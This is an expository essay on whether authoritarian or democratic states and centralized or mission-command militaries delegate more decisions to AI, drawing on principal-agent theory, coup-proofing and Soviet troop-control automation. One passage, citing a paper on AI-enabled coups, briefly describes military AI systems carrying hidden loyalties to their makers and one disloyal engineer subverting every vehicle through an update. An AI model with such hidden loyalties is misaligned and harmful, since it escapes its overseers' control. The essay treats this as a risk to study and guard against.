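# How regime type and command style affect what militaries hand over to AI

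## Regimes, command styles and what can be delegated to a machine

Delegation means giving another person or a machine the power to make a decision that one could have made oneself. Armed forces have always delegated, because no general can aim every gun. They can now also delegate to software, which can sort intelligence, propose a plan, pick out a target and, in some weapons, fire. How much a military delegates to software depends on what the technology can do and may also depend on politics. Do authoritarian states delegate more to machines than democracies do? Do militaries that decide everything at the top delegate more to machines than those that leave junior officers room to choose?

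*Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018) argues that autocracies and democracies both have reasons to automate their militaries. An autocrat who distrusts his people can rely on fewer of them to fight if he gives some military decisions to algorithms. An elected government can use machines to keep its soldiers out of danger and lighten the burden of war on the population. The two arguments are equally good, so these reasons alone cannot settle which kind of government automates more.

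The effect of command style is just as uncertain. A general who wants his orders carried out to the letter might welcome a machine that does exactly that, or might refuse to let anything make decisions out of his sight. By contrast, *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* suggests that Western militaries, with their long habit of decentralised decisions, may be especially well placed to use AI to empower subordinates instead of monitoring them. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, from the research organisation RAND, counts centralised versus decentralised command among the four, but offers only a preliminary assessment.

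### Two kinds of difference between militaries

Regime type is how a state is ruled. Regimes are usually divided into democracies and autocracies, but an autocracy can be run by a party, a group of officers or a single man, and each produces a different kind of army. Talmadge (2016), in *Different Threats, Different Militaries*, attributes these differences to the ruler's fear of a coup. A well-organised single-party state has little reason to fear one, but a personal dictator has strong reason to, since a rival need only arrest or kill him to take over. So does a junta, because its own seizure of power showed its officers how to stage a coup. Rulers who fear a coup turn to coup-proofing, the measures that keep an army from overthrowing its government. They pass over the ablest officers, restrict training, stop commanders from talking to one another and move even small tactical decisions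 up to headquarters.

That last measure is an extreme form of centralized command, in which senior commanders decide in detail and subordinates carry out the orders. Under mission command, superiors state the aim and the limits, and subordinates choose how to reach the aim. American joint doctrine, quoted in Hill and Niemi's *The Trouble with Mission Command* (2017), defines it as operations "through decentralized execution based upon mission-type orders", meaning orders that give the purpose of an operation but leave out most of the method. Few commanders work purely in one style. The US Marine Corps acknowledged this in a 1996 manual, which made the mix depend on the task, the enemy and, above all, the quality of the people involved.

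### Where mission command came from

The idea is Prussian, and its German name is *Auftragstaktik*, from the word for task or mission. Sonnenberger (2013), in *Initiative within the Philosophy of Auftragstaktik*, traces it to 1806, when Prussia's defeat by Napoleon at Jena and Auerstedt gave military reformers the chance to train officers to act for themselves. Stahel, in *Auftragstaktik (Mission Command)*, gives those reformers less credit and dates the real beginning to 16 December 1858. On that day the Prussian Prince Regent told his generals to oppose "premature intervention by superiors", which he believed stifled subordinates' independence and spoiled their enjoyment of the service.

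Breech-loading rifles forced infantry to spread out, so young officers could not wait for orders from the rear. In the wars of German unification, between 1864 and 1871, many acted on their own judgment. Opponents known as "normal-tacticians" wanted binding drill because they feared that such independence would disperse the mass and firepower an attack needed. The German army rejected their view in its field manual of 1888 and again in its drill regulations of 1906. Its 1933 manual, *Truppenführung* ("troop leading"), required leaders to allow subordinates freedom of action as long as this did not endanger the leader's intent.

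It is unclear how closely German officers followed the manual. Stahel relies on the historian Marco Sigg, who studied three German divisions in the Second World War and found that junior commanders seldom acted independently. Radio and the habit of leading from the front let their superiors direct them closely. In 1944 a training officer put the proportions at 95 per cent adherence to orders and 5 per cent deviation. Senior commanders, by contrast, took so much freedom that they sometimes contradicted the intent of their orders. Sonnenberger views the lower ranks more favourably and describes sergeants who took charge when their officers were missing or their orders no longer fitted the situation. But his cases are mostly successes that later writers chose to remember, and Sigg's divisions were largely fighting on the defensive, so neither body of evidence covers the whole army.

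The radio finding is relevant to AI. Prussian generals delegated partly because they could not see or speak to the people doing the fighting. Hill and Niemi call mission command a legacy of those limits and expect better sensors and networks to weaken the case for it. But American commanders in Iraq and Afghanistan had radios, and according to the commentary site War on the Rocks, centralized control still failed to keep pace with events there, which is why mission command revived in the United States after 2012.

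### Dictatorships that delegate and democracies that do not

Command style does not simply follow from regime type. Talmadge's examples of armies that came close to the decentralized ideal in conventional war are those of Israel, the United States and North Vietnam, which was a one-party dictatorship. Her examples of coup-proofed, centralized armies are those of Iraq for much of Saddam Hussein's rule, Argentina under its junta of 1976 to 1983, and the Soviet Union between 1937 and 1941. China's People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party, is for now closer to this second group. RAND (2026) reports that Beijing strongly prefers political control through centralized command, though some Chinese military researchers argue for mission command.

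Democracies have centralized command too. Between the world wars, the French army taught the "conducted battle", which was directed from the top. *Au contact* (Passmore, 2026) describes regulations that forbade small infantry groups to improvise, and Small Wars Journal describes units moving between phase lines on strict timetables. The French loosened the rules somewhat in 1936. The US Air Force now endorses mission command, yet *Evolving the Command and Control of Airpower* (Mulgund) lists nuclear employment, offensive cyber operations and politically sensitive missions among the operations that may need centralized execution. A single democratic military can therefore use both command styles, depending on the operation.

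| | Mission command | Centralized command |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy | Israel and the United States in conventional war | France in the 1920s and early 1930s; American nuclear forces |
| Autocracy | North Vietnam; the Wehrmacht, chiefly its senior commanders, until December 1941 | Iraq under Saddam Hussein; Argentina, 1976–1983; the Soviet Union, 1937–1941; the PLA |

The command style of the Wehrmacht, Nazi Germany's armed forces, changed in December 1941 even though the regime did not. On 16 December, with the advance into Russia failing, Hitler forbade all retreats on pain of court martial. Sonnenberger describes what happened to generals who kept using their own judgment. Heinz Guderian asked to interpret the order flexibly and lost his command within days. Hans von Sponeck pulled his troops out of the Kerch peninsula, in Crimea, after Soviet landings threatened to cut them off. A tribunal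 under Hermann Göring sentenced him to death. Hitler reduced the sentence to prison, but the SS leader Heinrich Himmler had him killed in 1944. Stalin moved in the other direction. Talmadge notes that he pushed the Red Army towards practices suited to winning battles as the German invasion became a greater danger to him than his own officers.

Regime type and command style are still related. Coup fears are most common in personal and military dictatorships, so autocracies tend to centralize command, and comparing the United States with Saddam's Iraq doesn't separate the effects of regime type from those of command style. Democracies with centralized command and autocracies with decentralized command are more useful cases. They also show that armies centralize for different reasons. Saddam feared what capable officers might do to him, while French generals doubted that short-service conscripts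 and reserve sergeants could cope. Passmore finds that in 1925 five of eight senior corps commanders opposed small combat groups because they thought reserve sergeants incapable of leading them. A machine might appeal to both kinds of leader, but as a solution to different problems.

### Who decides, and what there is to decide

When an artillery battery detects a column of trucks, the corps commander can insist on approving any fire himself, leave the choice to the captain on the spot, or let software open fire whenever the sensors match a description written beforehand. A military that rarely lets subordinates decide may still readily let machines do so. Principal-agent theory, the study of how people get others to act for them, applies to the captain because he has information and interests of his own. The software has only the description and its sensors. If the corps staff wrote the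 description, automating the battery takes the decision away from the captain and moves much of it up to headquarters, even though nobody there sees the trucks.

Hill and Niemi expect this to happen on a large scale. They reason that militaries will fully automate the tactical level first, with many robots coordinating at machine speed. A lieutenant will rarely be able to improve on the robots' choices, because he would have to assess the situation faster than they did and then pass on a correction without disrupting their coordination. The decisions that still count will therefore be those higher commanders make about how to use the system. This 2017 forecast depends on the machines working as a coordinated mass, and a soldier with a single drone could have more discretion than before.

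Discussions of military AI usually describe human control by position relative to a "loop", the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. A human *in* the loop must approve each action. A human *on* the loop can stop the machine but need not approve anything. With the human *out* of the loop, the machine acts without approval and nobody can stop it. *Governing Acceleration* (Oxford Political Review, 2026) defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and engages targets without direct human intervention at the point of use. Decision-support systems produce recommendations and leave a human formally in charge. The loop terms do not specify which human is involved. A president who must approve a strike and a corporal who must approve it are both "in the loop", although the difference between them is central to command style.

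The tasks that can be delegated also vary, from sorting data, as in Project Maven, the Pentagon's effort to have software analyse drone footage, to proposing plans, choosing targets and firing. Most public argument is about firing, but handing over an earlier step can weaken human control of a later one. For example, an officer who approves every strike from a list compiled by software still decides whether to fire but has handed over much of the targeting decision. Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, expects commanders and staffs to spend less time assembling information and more time interpreting it and judging uncertainty. This shift does less for human judgment if they have nothing to check the machine against. The Freeman Spogli Institute's *Who Holds the Reins?* raises the problem that a human who relies on the same inputs as the machine may be exercising oversight in name only.

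### Measuring willingness to delegate

Researchers can judge a state's willingness to delegate to machines from its doctrine, its purchases, and the authority its machines have in actual use. They ultimately want to know about actual use, but doctrine and purchases are easier to find, and either can mislead.

Doctrine is public in many countries and often vague on purpose. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which leaves plenty of room for argument over what is appropriate. Armies also fail to do what they teach. General Stephen Townsend, then head of the US Army's training command, admitted that many soldiers found mission command "confusing or insincere", according to the U.S. Army's *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of mission command*. The Army rewrote its manual partly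 to close what it called a "say-do gap". If an open military misjudges how it delegates to people, its statements about delegating to machines deserve some caution.

Purchases reflect much besides willingness to delegate, although they seem like stronger evidence of it because they cost money. Horowitz points out that rich countries with small populations have good reason to substitute machines for scarce recruits, whatever their politics. Internal rivalries also affect purchases. He blames bureaucratic resistance for the American failure to fund the X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on aircraft carriers by itself. Nor does a purchase determine the human's role. A pilot at a distant base flies the MQ-9 Reaper drone and decides when it fires. An autonomous version would have different software but look the same from outside, so counting drones does not show how many operate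 autonomously.

Authority in use is harder still to observe, because it can change within hours and leave no public trace. Speed can also change it without anyone giving an order. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, describes a gap between the authority a commander holds and the authority a fielded system exercises in the seconds before anyone can intervene. A human who is officially on the loop may therefore be unable to intervene in time.

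Secrecy biases comparisons between open and closed states. Journalists, courts and former soldiers can expose what a democracy's machines do, while evidence about a closed state comes mostly from its own military writings, its weapons displays and foreign intelligence estimates. Democracies may therefore seem to use more automation only because more of their use becomes public. Analysts can also make the opposite error and overestimate how much a closed state has automated. Horowitz observes that a rival's progress in AI is much harder to measure than the building of an aircraft carrier, which leads governments to assume the worst, and analysts can do the same.

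Even two democracies can be hard to compare fairly. A study from the Italian research institute T.wai compares Project Maven with Israel's AI targeting systems. The United States appears to stress procedural oversight, while Israel appears to have put speed first and tolerated more error. The difference may well be real, but the evidence on the United States comes partly from official statements and the evidence on Israel from investigative reporting, and these sources usually describe the same army differently. It is safer to compare doctrine with doctrine and reported use with reported use, though for closed states there are often no reports of use to compare.

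## Why a ruler might trust a machine more than an officer, or less

Horowitz argues that autocrats want to depend on fewer people and that elected governments want to lose fewer people. Both arguments concern the disadvantages to a ruler of using human beings. Scholars usually analyse these with principal-agent theory, in which a principal delegates a task and an agent carries it out. The American political scientist Peter Feaver applied the theory to civilians and their generals in his 2003 book *Armed Servants*. The article *Agency Theory* explains his model in detail and examines whether it suits African states.

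### Working and shirking

In Feaver's terms, a military is "working" when it diligently does what its civilian masters want and "shirking" when it does not. Even an energetic general is shirking if he campaigns for aims his government has rejected, or if he exaggerates the forces a mission needs because he would rather not carry it out. Civilians struggle to catch such exaggeration because they depend on the same general for advice. Choosing the right general is also hard because candidates have reason to look more obedient than they are. Feaver thinks it plausible, too, that the temperament that wins battles makes a man difficult to control.

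Civilians can monitor the military by narrowing what they delegate, for instance with rules of engagement, by screening officers before promoting them, or by sending inspectors. They can also rely on what Feaver calls "fire alarms", outsiders with their own reasons to complain, such as journalists, rival services and conscripts. Officers dislike intrusion, so civilians can reward good behaviour by promising to leave them alone. The Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld* notes that monitoring is likely to be less intrusive as it becomes more expensive.

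Feaver's main addition concerns punishment. Most principal-agent models assume that a principal who catches a shirker will punish him. Feaver drops that assumption, because armies have guns and attempts to punish them have sometimes set off coups. An officer therefore has to guess both whether his superiors will find out and whether they will dare to act. In simplified form, he works if

*gain from shirking < chance of detection × chance of punishment once detected × cost of the punishment*

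Even secure democracies vary in whether they punish insubordinate officers. Bessner and Lorber (2012), in *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment*, compare two American generals whose insubordination they consider beyond doubt. Douglas MacArthur defied Harry Truman during the Korean War, and Truman dismissed him. Colin Powell undermined Bill Clinton's plan to let gay people serve openly but kept his post.

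A machine that follows fixed rules has no career and no preferred policy, so it gains nothing by shirking. But fear of punishment cannot correct its behaviour, so if it does the wrong thing, someone has to find the fault and rewrite the rules. A ruler who replaces an officer with such a machine no longer has to manage the officer's incentives, but he does have to specify in advance what he wants and keep others from tampering with the rules.

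A ruler who replaces an officer with a machine loses the officer's ability to refuse. *Agency Theory* quotes a preference for "foolish working" over "enlightened shirking", on the principle that in a democracy elected civilians have the right to be wrong. Software comes close to being the perfect foolish worker. However, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that human control was necessary to avoid worldwide nuclear war, and that it is unclear whether military AI can leave room for the kind of disobedience that helped. A secure government may value an officer who would refuse a mad order, but a ruler who expects his officers to use refusal to remove him from power will see that willingness to disobey as a threat.

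### The guardianship dilemma

Feaver designed his theory for countries whose officers accept civilian rule, and he doubted that it would fit coup-prone states without major changes. He did allow that a coup is "the ultimate in shirking", since the agent makes himself the principal. *Agency Theory* is more optimistic that the theory can fit such states. It argues that as long as a real civilian government exists, it and the military are still bargaining, and outsiders can impose punishments that the government cannot. Its example is the intervention by southern African states in Lesotho in 1998, after a suspected coup.

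A force strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to remove him, a danger long known as the guardianship dilemma. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev 2015) cites figures showing that coups caused more than two-thirds of the unconstitutional changes of leader in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002. Rulers usually respond with coup-proofing. Besides imposing the restrictions on training and communication that Talmadge describes, they build parallel forces to balance the army, buy officers' goodwill, cap military budgets and recruit from groups that would lose from a change of regime. Saddam Hussein, for example, drew heavily on his own Sunni Arab minority. Moving decisions from officers to software could be another form of coup-proofing.

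McMahon and Slantchev think the dilemma, as scholars usually state it, is wrong. In their model a ruler chooses a general and decides how many troops and weapons to give him. The general stays loyal or attempts a coup, and then an outside threat arrives, which may be a foreign army or a rebellion. Let *P* be his chance of defeating that threat, *Q* his chance of winning a coup, *b* the benefit he enjoys as a loyal general (with personal rule worth 1), and *c* the cost of attempting a coup. Loyalty is worth *P* × *b* to him. A coup is worth *P* × *Q* − *c*, because he must win it and then survive the same threat. He rebels only if

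*P* × (*Q* − *b*) > *c*

More troops raise both *P* and *Q*, which is the familiar danger. But a stronger enemy lowers *P*, and with it the value of seizing power. Take invented values of 0.75 for *Q*, 0.3 for *b* and 0.2 for *c*. If the general has a 75 per cent chance of beating the enemy, the left side is about 0.34 and he rebels. If a stronger enemy cuts that chance to one in three, the left side falls to 0.15 and he stays loyal. A grave threat that both men understand therefore makes it safer to arm the general. Arming him is riskier when he knows more about the threat than the ruler does, because a ruler who wrongly expects a major war may give enough force for a coup to a general who knows that none is coming.

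McMahon and Slantchev find that the dilemma weakens as the ruler's estimate of the threat approaches the military's own. This suggests a use for AI that takes no decision away from any officer. A ruler with his own satellites, and software to interpret their data, could check what his generals tell him, provided the software does not rely on the generals' reports. McMahon and Slantchev also argue that a ruler does better with a competent officer and fewer resources than with a loyal but incompetent one who wastes what he is given. By the same reasoning, a ruler should avoid an obedient machine that wastes ammunition.

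Software could also watch the officers, as a cheaper version of Feaver's inspections. But plotters are rare, so even an accurate system would mostly flag loyal officers. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) makes this point about surveillance of citizens, and the same arithmetic applies to an army. Suppose that ten of 100,000 officers are plotting and a screening system judges 99 per cent of people correctly. It will probably flag all ten plotters, along with about 1,000 loyal officers. If the ruler purges everyone on the list, he loses many competent officers and gives those who remain a new reason to plot. If he raises the threshold to spare loyal officers, he risks missing the plot.

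In *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, Paine (2022) looks beyond coups to armies that stand aside while a crowd or a rebel force brings down the ruler. Competent armies often survive a change of regime intact, so their officers have little reason to fight for him. Paine finds that only radical movements, which threaten the whole elite, make a competent army reliably loyal. A ruler with this fear has limited use for a machine that advises generals and wants one that will fire on a crowd when soldiers won't.

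Some autocrats feel these fears less than others. Meng and Paine argue in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability* that regimes founded in rebellion are unusually durable because their leaders had to delegate to commanders during the fighting, and each learned to trust the other's promises. By this reasoning, a party that came to power through civil war, as China's did, should have felt less need to replace its officers with machines, at least while the wartime generation was in charge.

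### The arguments for the machine

Horowitz puts the autocratic case in a single sentence of *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, and the conclusion needs four premises:

- The ruler distrusts the people who would otherwise make the decisions.
- Software can make some of those decisions well enough.
- Handing them to software leaves him dependent on fewer people, or on people he trusts more.
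- Nobody can turn the software against him as easily as an officer could turn himself.

Horowitz states two of the premises, that rulers distrust their officers and that AI lets them rely less on people. He doesn't state the other two, which are harder to defend.

In 2016 the political scientist Heather Roff applied similar reasoning to repression at home. She expected autonomous weapons to spread, through open sales or a black market, to states that could not build them. She then drew on a theory that leaders stay in power by rewarding a "winning coalition", the group whose support they need. Repression has always required human enforcers, who want pay and status and may change their minds. A leader who could automate his police and militia would not have to give them pay or status, so he would need a smaller coalition and could frighten some of its members instead of paying them. Roff conceded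 that institutions need people and that terror may eventually provoke revolt, but she pointed out that nobody has yet seen a system of repression without human enforcers.

A weaker form of her argument holds without full autonomy. If remotely operated robots controlled the streets, their operators could sit in a few guarded buildings far from the crowd, and the software could record every command they gave. A small number of trusted men could then supervise a large force.

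The democratic argument depends on voters, because elected leaders lose support when soldiers die. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes these human losses as a political barrier to war. The barrier exists because democratic leaders are agents too. In the chain of delegation that Air University's *A Primer on US Civil–Military Relations for National Security* describes, the public delegates to the government, which delegates to the military. An elected leader who can fight without risking many soldiers escapes some of the public's control. His motive resembles the autocrat's in that each gains freedom from people whose cooperation he would otherwise need.

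### Where the premises are weak

Talmadge's cases show that distrust is more a trait of insecure rulers than of autocracies as a class. These rulers don't all distrust the same people. A ruler who fears that his generals will arrest him wants to limit what they can order, while one who fears that conscripts will desert wants to need fewer of them. Replacing conscripts with robots that obey the generals solves the desertion problem but makes the generals more dangerous, because they no longer have to persuade thousands of men to follow them into the capital.

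In *Artificial Intelligence in War*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020) give a reason to doubt that software can decide well enough. They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as whether a shape in an image is a tank. Judgment means deciding what outcomes are worth, such as how many civilian deaths would be too many to accept for destroying the tank. Machine learning makes prediction easier, and because prediction is used together with judgment, they expect AI to make human judgment more valuable in war, much as cheaper bread increases the demand for butter.

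Goldfarb and Lindsay argued in 2020 that how far a machine can replace people depends on how good the data are and how easily someone can define the goal in advance. Logistics has plentiful data and clear goals, so it suits automation. Strategy has neither, so it suits humans. Intelligence and planning have plenty of data but require hard judgments, so they need people and machines together. The dangerous combination is a clear goal with poor data, because the machine will act on the wrong target with high confidence. An insecure ruler most wants to take judgment away from his officers, but judgment is the part of a decision that Goldfarb and Lindsay consider least suited to machines. They were writing about systems that predict. Systems that also draft and revise plans weaken their case for human planners, but a person still has to decide what a plan is meant to achieve.

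The third premise, reduced dependence, leaves out the people who program the machine, supply its data, repair it and install its updates. Each of them is a new agent. They may be fewer than the officers they replace, and the ruler may find them easier to watch, but their work is harder for him to understand. A single act of sabotage can also spread further, because a disloyal engineer with access to an update might bring over every vehicle that installs it, whereas a disloyal colonel brings only his own regiment. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) examines the general danger, including systems with hidden loyalties to their makers, and advises governments to buy military AI from several independent suppliers. This is the same coup-proofing method as keeping parallel forces, with companies in place of armies. Most of the paper's scenarios assume AI much more capable than the systems of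 2025, but whoever builds a less capable machine may also control it.

In a civilian case in China, a central automated system gave local officials a new power, which they used for their own purposes. During the pandemic, a "health code" on each person's phone turned green, yellow or red and determined where that person could go. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that in 2022 officials in Henan province reportedly turned the codes of angry bank depositors red to stop them from travelling to a protest.

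The best evidence on Roff's argument comes from Iran, though Henan is also relevant. After the protests of 2022, the government installed AI-driven cameras to catch women who broke the dress code. The cameras neither ended the defiance nor prevented the much larger uprising of January 2026. Anastasopoulos and Lian attribute the regime's survival to live ammunition, foreign militias and a death toll that may have exceeded 30,000. To put down the uprising, the regime still needed people willing to shoot, and it brought some of them in from abroad. This does not refute Roff, because Iran had automated only surveillance, but it does show how much of the coalition a ruler still needs when he automates nothing else.

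Democracies are presumed to be averse to casualties, which gives them a reason to move people away from the battlefield. Remotely piloted drones already keep their pilots out of danger, so the wish to save soldiers' lives is a reason to let software choose the target only if an enemy can jam the link or the action is too fast for a distant operator. Horowitz does argue, however, that AI would reduce the need for personnel even further than remote control does. Replacing people also removes some of Feaver's fire alarms, such as conscripts who can write home about what their units are doing.

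### What the machine learns from

*Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace 2022) gives the most direct reason to expect autocracies to do badly with AI. Governments learn whether their policies work from elections, newspapers, protests and official reports. Autocracies suppress most of these and distort the rest, since officials misreport the figures their careers depend on. A system trained on such information will repeat the leader's own assumptions and make them look mathematically sound. Democracies also have biased data, but people harmed by the bias can complain publicly and have some chance of getting it corrected.

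Their account of the first weeks of COVID-19 shows why automation may not help when local officials don't want to report bad news. After the SARS outbreak of 2003, China built an internet-based system that could quickly report disease to Beijing. In Wuhan the local authorities did not use it, punished the doctor who raised the alarm and kept reporting no new cases until important political meetings had ended.

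Farrell later described these arguments as "plausibility claims". *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (Farrell, 2023) turns to a proper test by the political scientist Eddie Yang. Yang took ten million posts from the Chinese social network Weibo and scored them with a political-sensitivity model from a Chinese company. He found that, because of self-censorship, the data contained too little of the language people would use in a crisis. More Weibo data barely improved the model, but adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter, which China does not censor, improved it considerably. Yang calls this the "authoritarian data problem", and his paper *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* states the general rule that more repression leaves less useful information for training.

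Repression should distort data about an enemy less than it distorts social media. Weibo users censor themselves because they fear their government, but that fear doesn't change how an enemy tank looks on camera, and enemies try to deceive democracies too. The problem should be worst where software learns from a military's reports about itself, such as readiness figures, exercise results and assessments of commanders. If officers inflate those reports, as the PLA has acknowledged some of its own do, a planning tool trained on them will overrate the army. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine* suggests that the distortion grows with time. In its model, repression raises the stakes for a dictator, who then puts more weight on loyalty than competence, makes more mistakes and ends up in an "informational bubble". He would be most eager to replace his officers with machines when the information those machines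 rely on was getting worse.

### Rules from the top, action at the edge

Trust aside, a machine can move authority up to headquarters, as the automated artillery battery does, or down to junior people. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect authority to move up when someone can specify the judgment in advance, because one decision at the top then covers thousands of cases: "The commander commands, and the machines faithfully execute." If the cases vary too much, someone close to the action has to interpret each prediction, so junior people make more of the decisions. They expect this to be more common in war, and they want corporals who understand both village politics and the software they use.

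A single autonomous machine can decentralize and centralize command at the same time. *Meaningful human command* (2023) proposes "advance control directives", instructions that people write beforehand for autonomous systems that will operate out of contact for a set period. A submarine drone under such a directive would act alone, and in that sense authority would be fully decentralized. Yet no sailor would exercise any discretion, because a staff would have set the rules before the drone sailed. Nuclear forces face a related choice between assertive control, which keeps the ability to fire at the top, and delegative control, which passes it down early.

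Weapons run by software with fixed rules appeal to a commander who dislikes initiative in subordinates, because he can spread firepower widely without giving subordinates more discretion. But such software cannot depart from a plan that no longer makes sense, as a subordinate under mission command is allowed to do. Software flexible enough to do so would bring back some of the uncertainty the commander wanted to avoid.

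### An illustrative calculation

The following numbers are invented to show how the arguments interact, and they do not estimate any real risk. Suppose that a wrong decision does a ruler 100 units of harm and a betrayal does 1,000, because he may lose power or his life. An officer in an insecure regime makes the wrong decision 10 per cent of the time and betrays the ruler 2 per cent of the time. The available machine is wrong 25 per cent of the time, but enemies or plotters subvert it only 0.3 per cent of the time. A secure ruler has equally able officers, who betray him only 0.05 per cent of the time.

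| Who decides | Expected cost of errors | Expected cost of betrayal or subversion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer under an insecure ruler | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Officer under a secure ruler | 10 | 0.5 | 10.5 |
| Machine | 25 | 3 | 28 |
| Machine trained on bad data, wrong 30 per cent of the time | 30 | 3 | 33 |

The insecure ruler chooses the machine, which scores 28 to the officer's 30 (lower is better), although it makes two and a half times as many mistakes. The secure ruler keeps his officer. Bad data raise the machine's score to 33, and the insecure ruler then does better with the officer he fears. So Horowitz can be right that an autocrat wants machines in place of officers, even if Farrell, Newman and Wallace are also right that bad data can keep him from getting one that serves him better.

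Even a modest doubt about his engineers would be enough to stop the insecure ruler from automating. If the chance of subversion rises from 0.3 to 0.5 per cent, the expected loss from the machine trained on good data rises to 30 and its advantage disappears. However, soldiers and civilians suffer most of the harm from errors, while a coup harms the ruler himself, so a dictator who hardly cares about the errors would automate sooner than these figures imply.

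If the machine's error rate falls below 7.5 per cent while the chance of subversion stays at 0.3 per cent, even the secure ruler expects to lose less by relying on the machine than on his officer. Both rulers then automate, though for different reasons. Differences between regimes should therefore be widest where machines are somewhat worse than people, and should shrink where machines are plainly better.

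### Predictions

The arguments lead to predictions that can fail:

- At a given level of technology, rulers who fear coups should give machines more authority than secure rulers do, whether the secure rulers are democrats or party leaders. If democracies and secure one-party states differ as much as democracies and personal dictatorships, something other than fear of officers is at work.
- Insecure rulers should automate the watching of officers and crowds before they automate battlefield decisions, and they should keep the builders of those systems under close political control.
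- Where speed makes human decision hopeless, as in defence against incoming missiles, regime type should make little difference.
- Centralized militaries should prefer machines whose rules headquarters writes and nobody below can change. Militaries that practise mission command should more often buy tools that junior leaders can direct or adapt for themselves.
- Democracies should move from remote control to autonomy mainly when jamming or speed makes remote control fail, because remote control already protects their soldiers.
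- Autocracies' systems should disappoint them most where the data come from their own officers' reports, and least where the data come from sensors pointed at the enemy.

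## The Soviet effort to automate troop control

The Soviet Union offers an early test of these predictions. Its armed forces combined party rule with strongly centralized command, and from the early 1960s they tried to automate that command with computers. Ten years earlier, the subject had been politically dangerous. In 1950 the journalist Boris Agapov mocked capitalists for dreaming of replacing human soldiers, who might refuse to fight for them, with obedient robots. Nautilus' *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union* (2015), by the historian Slava Gerovitch, describes how Soviet writers later denounced cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines, living things and societies. Meanwhile, Soviet engineers were secretly building computers for the military. The campaign weakened after Stalin died in 1953, and by 1961 the Communist Party's programme treated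 cybernetics as crucial to building communism.

The Soviet army began testing automation in the field in 1961. *The Use of New Technical Means in Troop Control* (Bogorodskiy and Khabarov, 1978) describes large experimental exercises that year and the next. "Troop control" was the Soviet term for all the work of command, from gathering information and making decisions to giving orders and checking that units carried them out. The CIA obtained many such texts and translated them in the 1970s, often a decade or so after Soviet officers wrote them. Most come from the secret edition of the journal *Military Thought*, which only division commanders and above received, so the writers could be frank about failures. But their superiors also read it, so they were unlikely to write that the party distrusted its generals.

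### Staffs slower than their weapons

Marshal Matvey Zakharov, a Chief of the General Staff, complained in 1963 that troop control had advanced only slightly since the end of the Second World War, while weapons had advanced much further. His article, translated by the CIA as *Raising Troop Control to the Level of Modern Requirements* (1975), describes exercises in which commanders often took eight to ten hours or more to reach a decision at a single level of command. The commander of one front, a wartime group of armies, needed about nine hours to decide to move his troops forward. In some exercises a front's staff worked from information three to four hours old, and troops on the march can cover 100 to 130 kilometres in that time.

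Zakharov thought some of this could be done without computers. He criticised commanders who sat through long briefings because they had no decision of their own, and staffs that drew elaborate maps only to impress a superior. He suggested putting combat orders on pink paper so that clerks would send them first. He wanted smaller headquarters, because the headquarters of a front had grown to 1,300 people, and he reported that a new structure had cut that number by 45 per cent. In the longer run he expected mobile computers to collate incoming data and "automatically find the optimal variant for the decision".

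### The arithmetic of retaliation

In 1968 Major General Anureyev and Colonel Khabarov put the problem into a formula for students at the General Staff Academy. Their secret lecture is available in English as the CIA's *Principles of the Automation and Mechanization of Troop Control* (1976). An order is useful only if

*control time + action time ≤ critical time*

Control time is the time needed to collect information, process it, decide, and send out the order. Action time is the time the forces need to carry out the order. Critical time is the point after which the information is too out of date for the order to achieve its purpose.

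Anureyev and Khabarov applied the formula to a retaliatory nuclear strike. In their example, newer missiles already at full readiness took three minutes to launch, and an older design took 20. Warning came from either radar or a space system. The attacking missile was either a Polaris A-3 launched from an American submarine or a Minuteman launched from a silo in the United States. The table gives the minutes left for the whole control cycle.

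| Soviet missile and source of warning | Against Polaris A-3 | Against Minuteman |
|---|---|---|
| Newer missile, radar | 12 | 14 |
| Newer missile, space system | 17 | 30 |
| Older missile, radar | −5 | −3 |
| Older missile, space system | 0 | 13 |

The two officers assumed that radar would give 15 minutes' warning of a Polaris attack, including the time needed to launch. A missile that took 20 minutes to launch would therefore be five minutes too late even if the leadership decided instantly, and no computer could change that. The newer missile left 12 minutes to confirm the attack, decide and get the order to the launch crews, so any time a machine saved on messages or calculations gave the leadership longer to decide.

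Anureyev and Khabarov stressed the "enormous effect" of warning from space. By their own figures, though, the faster missile gave the leadership more extra time to think than the space system did. The missile added 17 minutes in every case, while the space system added five against Polaris and 16 against Minuteman.

A state can also save time by letting someone lower down decide, because a local commander with authority to fire doesn't have to wait for headquarters. *Soviet Command and Control in an Historical Context* (Kern, 1981), a thesis by a US Army captain, cites three Soviet writers on air defence who pointed out that the delays at each level of command add up. They concluded that the less time air defence has, the more independence its lower levels need. The 1968 lecture doesn't discuss delegating decisions in this way for strategic missiles. It also assumes that someone at the top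 is still able to decide, a condition that the later Soviet system Perimeter did not require.

### What the commander kept

The lecture stresses that "at no stage" does a computer replace the commander. Anureyev and Khabarov distinguished automatic systems, which people only monitor, from automated ones, in which the commander remains the main factor and the machine helps him analyse the situation. They allowed automatic systems only for weapons and equipment, such as guiding a missile or an interceptor aircraft to its target, and wanted automated systems for large formations. In today's terms, an automatic system has a human on the loop at most, and an automated one is decision support.

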